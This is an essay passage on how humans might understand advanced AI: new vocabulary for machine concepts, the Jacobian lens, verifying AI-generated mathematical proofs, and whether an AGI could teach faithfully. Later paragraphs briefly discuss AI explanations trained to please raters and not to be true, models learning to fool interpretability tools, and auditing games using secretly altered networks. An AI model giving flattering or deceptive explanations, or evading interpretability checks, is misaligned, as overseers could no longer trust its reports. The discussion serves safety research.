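A grandmaster can learn from examples because each example is small. In larger subjects, people would need some way to talk about a machine's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this requires new words. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, so existing human words will distort a machine's concepts. A useful new word should apply in many situations but still convey something precise.

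They demonstrate the idea with two new words, one that controls how long a language model's answers are and one that makes its answers more varied. The examples show that people can agree on a word with a machine. But people already understand length and variety and can name them. A concept that only the machine has is harder, because someone would have to teach people what the word for it means, as with Thurston's "manifold".

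Some of what happens inside a language model may already be close to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at the AI company Anthropic. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This reveals which concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment.

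Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought, a small part of the brain's activity that people can report and reason with while the rest runs automatically. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the reportable part in a band of the model's intermediate layers. The argument here doesn't depend on whether any of this is conscious.

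The J-space is encouraging because it lets researchers identify the concepts a model is using without relying on the model's own account. But if the comparison with the brain is right, most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. The lens also identifies a concept by the words it leads to, so if a model had a concept with no word for it, the lens would presumably miss it or show a mixture of loosely related words. Even when a concept can be put into words, that isn't always enough for people to understand it, as with Thurston's 37th definition of the derivative.

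### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians can now check some machine-made results without understanding them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an AI model, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its ordinary prices. People then used the same model to write up the arguments as manuscripts, and the model formalized them.

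Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language so strict that a simple program can check every step. Checking a proof that hasn't been formalized can take a great deal of expert time. In February 2026, OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review.

The quantity soon became a problem too. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, one of these strict languages, and the company said the results it had not formalized could contain errors. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript by hand, all 722 would take about 28 years of work, while a computer can check formal proofs far faster.

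However, the program only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone accidentally defines a kind of object that can't exist, for example, every claim about all such objects becomes true. And a mathematician who knows that a statement is correct may not know why it holds, or whether the method would work on a similar problem. They are in much the same position as Hardwig's physicists, except that perhaps no human has followed the part they take on trust.

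That needn't be permanent. OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, according to OpenAI, the result had inspired further developments in mathematics and computer science. If people made those developments, at least some mathematicians understood the argument well enough to build on it. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but follow-up work by people is the right kind of evidence to look for.

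The mathematician Terence Tao is fairly optimistic. Willison (2026) relays Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which large, decentralized groups of people and machines divide up difficult problems. The people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. People would still understand the overall argument as long as they kept the creative parts, but the burden of knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will.

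### Whether an AGI could teach what it knows

An AGI that knew far more than people might also be an excellent teacher. It could look for simpler ways to state what it knew and identify which prerequisite a student lacked. Good calculus textbooks took decades to appear, but an AGI might write the equivalent for its own discoveries within days. Olah and Carter's complaint that nobody gets paid to explain research would no longer matter much.

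Good teaching would help people keep up only if the frontier didn't move too quickly. Suppose a newcomer is G years of study away from the frontier, and each year of discoveries adds another m years of study. Someone who does nothing but learn will reach the frontier after

G / (1 − m)

years. If G is 5 and m is 0.5, this takes 10 years. If m is 0.9, it takes 50. If m is 1 or more, the newcomer never arrives. Now suppose that better explanations halve the time needed to learn anything. In the second case, G falls to 2.5 and m to 0.45, and the wait drops from 50 years to about four and a half. Compression can therefore make an enormous difference when people are only just managing to keep up. It makes much less difference if an AGI adds ten years of study every year, because halving that still leaves five.

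In Jones's model, too, people would become broader without catching up. If an AGI's teaching let people learn the same material with a quarter of the effort, their breadth would double with ε = 2. The system in the earlier example increased its breadth tenfold, so the ratio of its breadth to theirs would still be five times what it was at the start.

People might instead rely on a chain of systems. Some researchers expect moderately superhuman systems to keep using concepts we can understand, and suggest these systems could examine more capable ones for us. Hubinger similarly thinks the decline in interpretability past human level on Olah's curve may apply only to an unaided human, and that interpretability could stay high for someone with AI assistance. That might be enough to supervise an AGI, but it wouldn't mean that people understood the last system in the chain, since they would be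 trusting the first system's report about the second, and so on.

All of this assumes that the explanations are faithful. Learners tend to accept an explanation when it makes sense to them, but a wrong or badly oversimplified one can also make sense. Developers could easily make the problem worse by training a system on people's ratings of its explanations, which would reward it for satisfying people whether or not it told them the truth. Hubinger quotes a similar warning from Olah and his coauthors that a model trained to look right when examined with an interpretability tool may learn to fool the tool's users.

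Learners could partly protect themselves by testing what they were taught on new cases, as the grandmasters did. Someone other than the teacher should choose the cases, because a teacher could pick ones where a bad explanation happens to work. But good predictions don't prove that an explanation is right. Astronomers predicted the planets' movements quite well with Ptolemy's epicycles, even though his model was wrong.

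Researchers with access to the system's internals could do more. If an AGI says it chose a drug because of a certain protein, they could suppress its representation of that protein and see whether it still chooses the drug. Gabriel Goh, then a colleague of Olah's, proposed a stricter standard in the discussion of Hubinger's post. Under his working definition, an interpretable version of a network is faithful if it can replace the original without affecting the accuracy of the results.

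Olah's team also used an "auditing game" to test its tools. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. Teachers could adapt this by mixing subtly false explanations with true ones and seeing how often learners noticed. A group that couldn't detect the planted errors would have little reason to trust its feeling that it understood the rest.

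These tests check whether an explanation matches how the system works. The system could still be wrong about the world, and people would need ordinary experiments to find that out.

A faithful explanation may also be too long for anyone to read. Olah thought a complete translation of a neural network into code that humans can understand might be as big as Linux, an operating system with tens of millions of lines. A team could divide up the reading, but would then face Hardwig's problem. A shorter version would leave things out, and a learner who had read only that version couldn't tell whether the omissions mattered.
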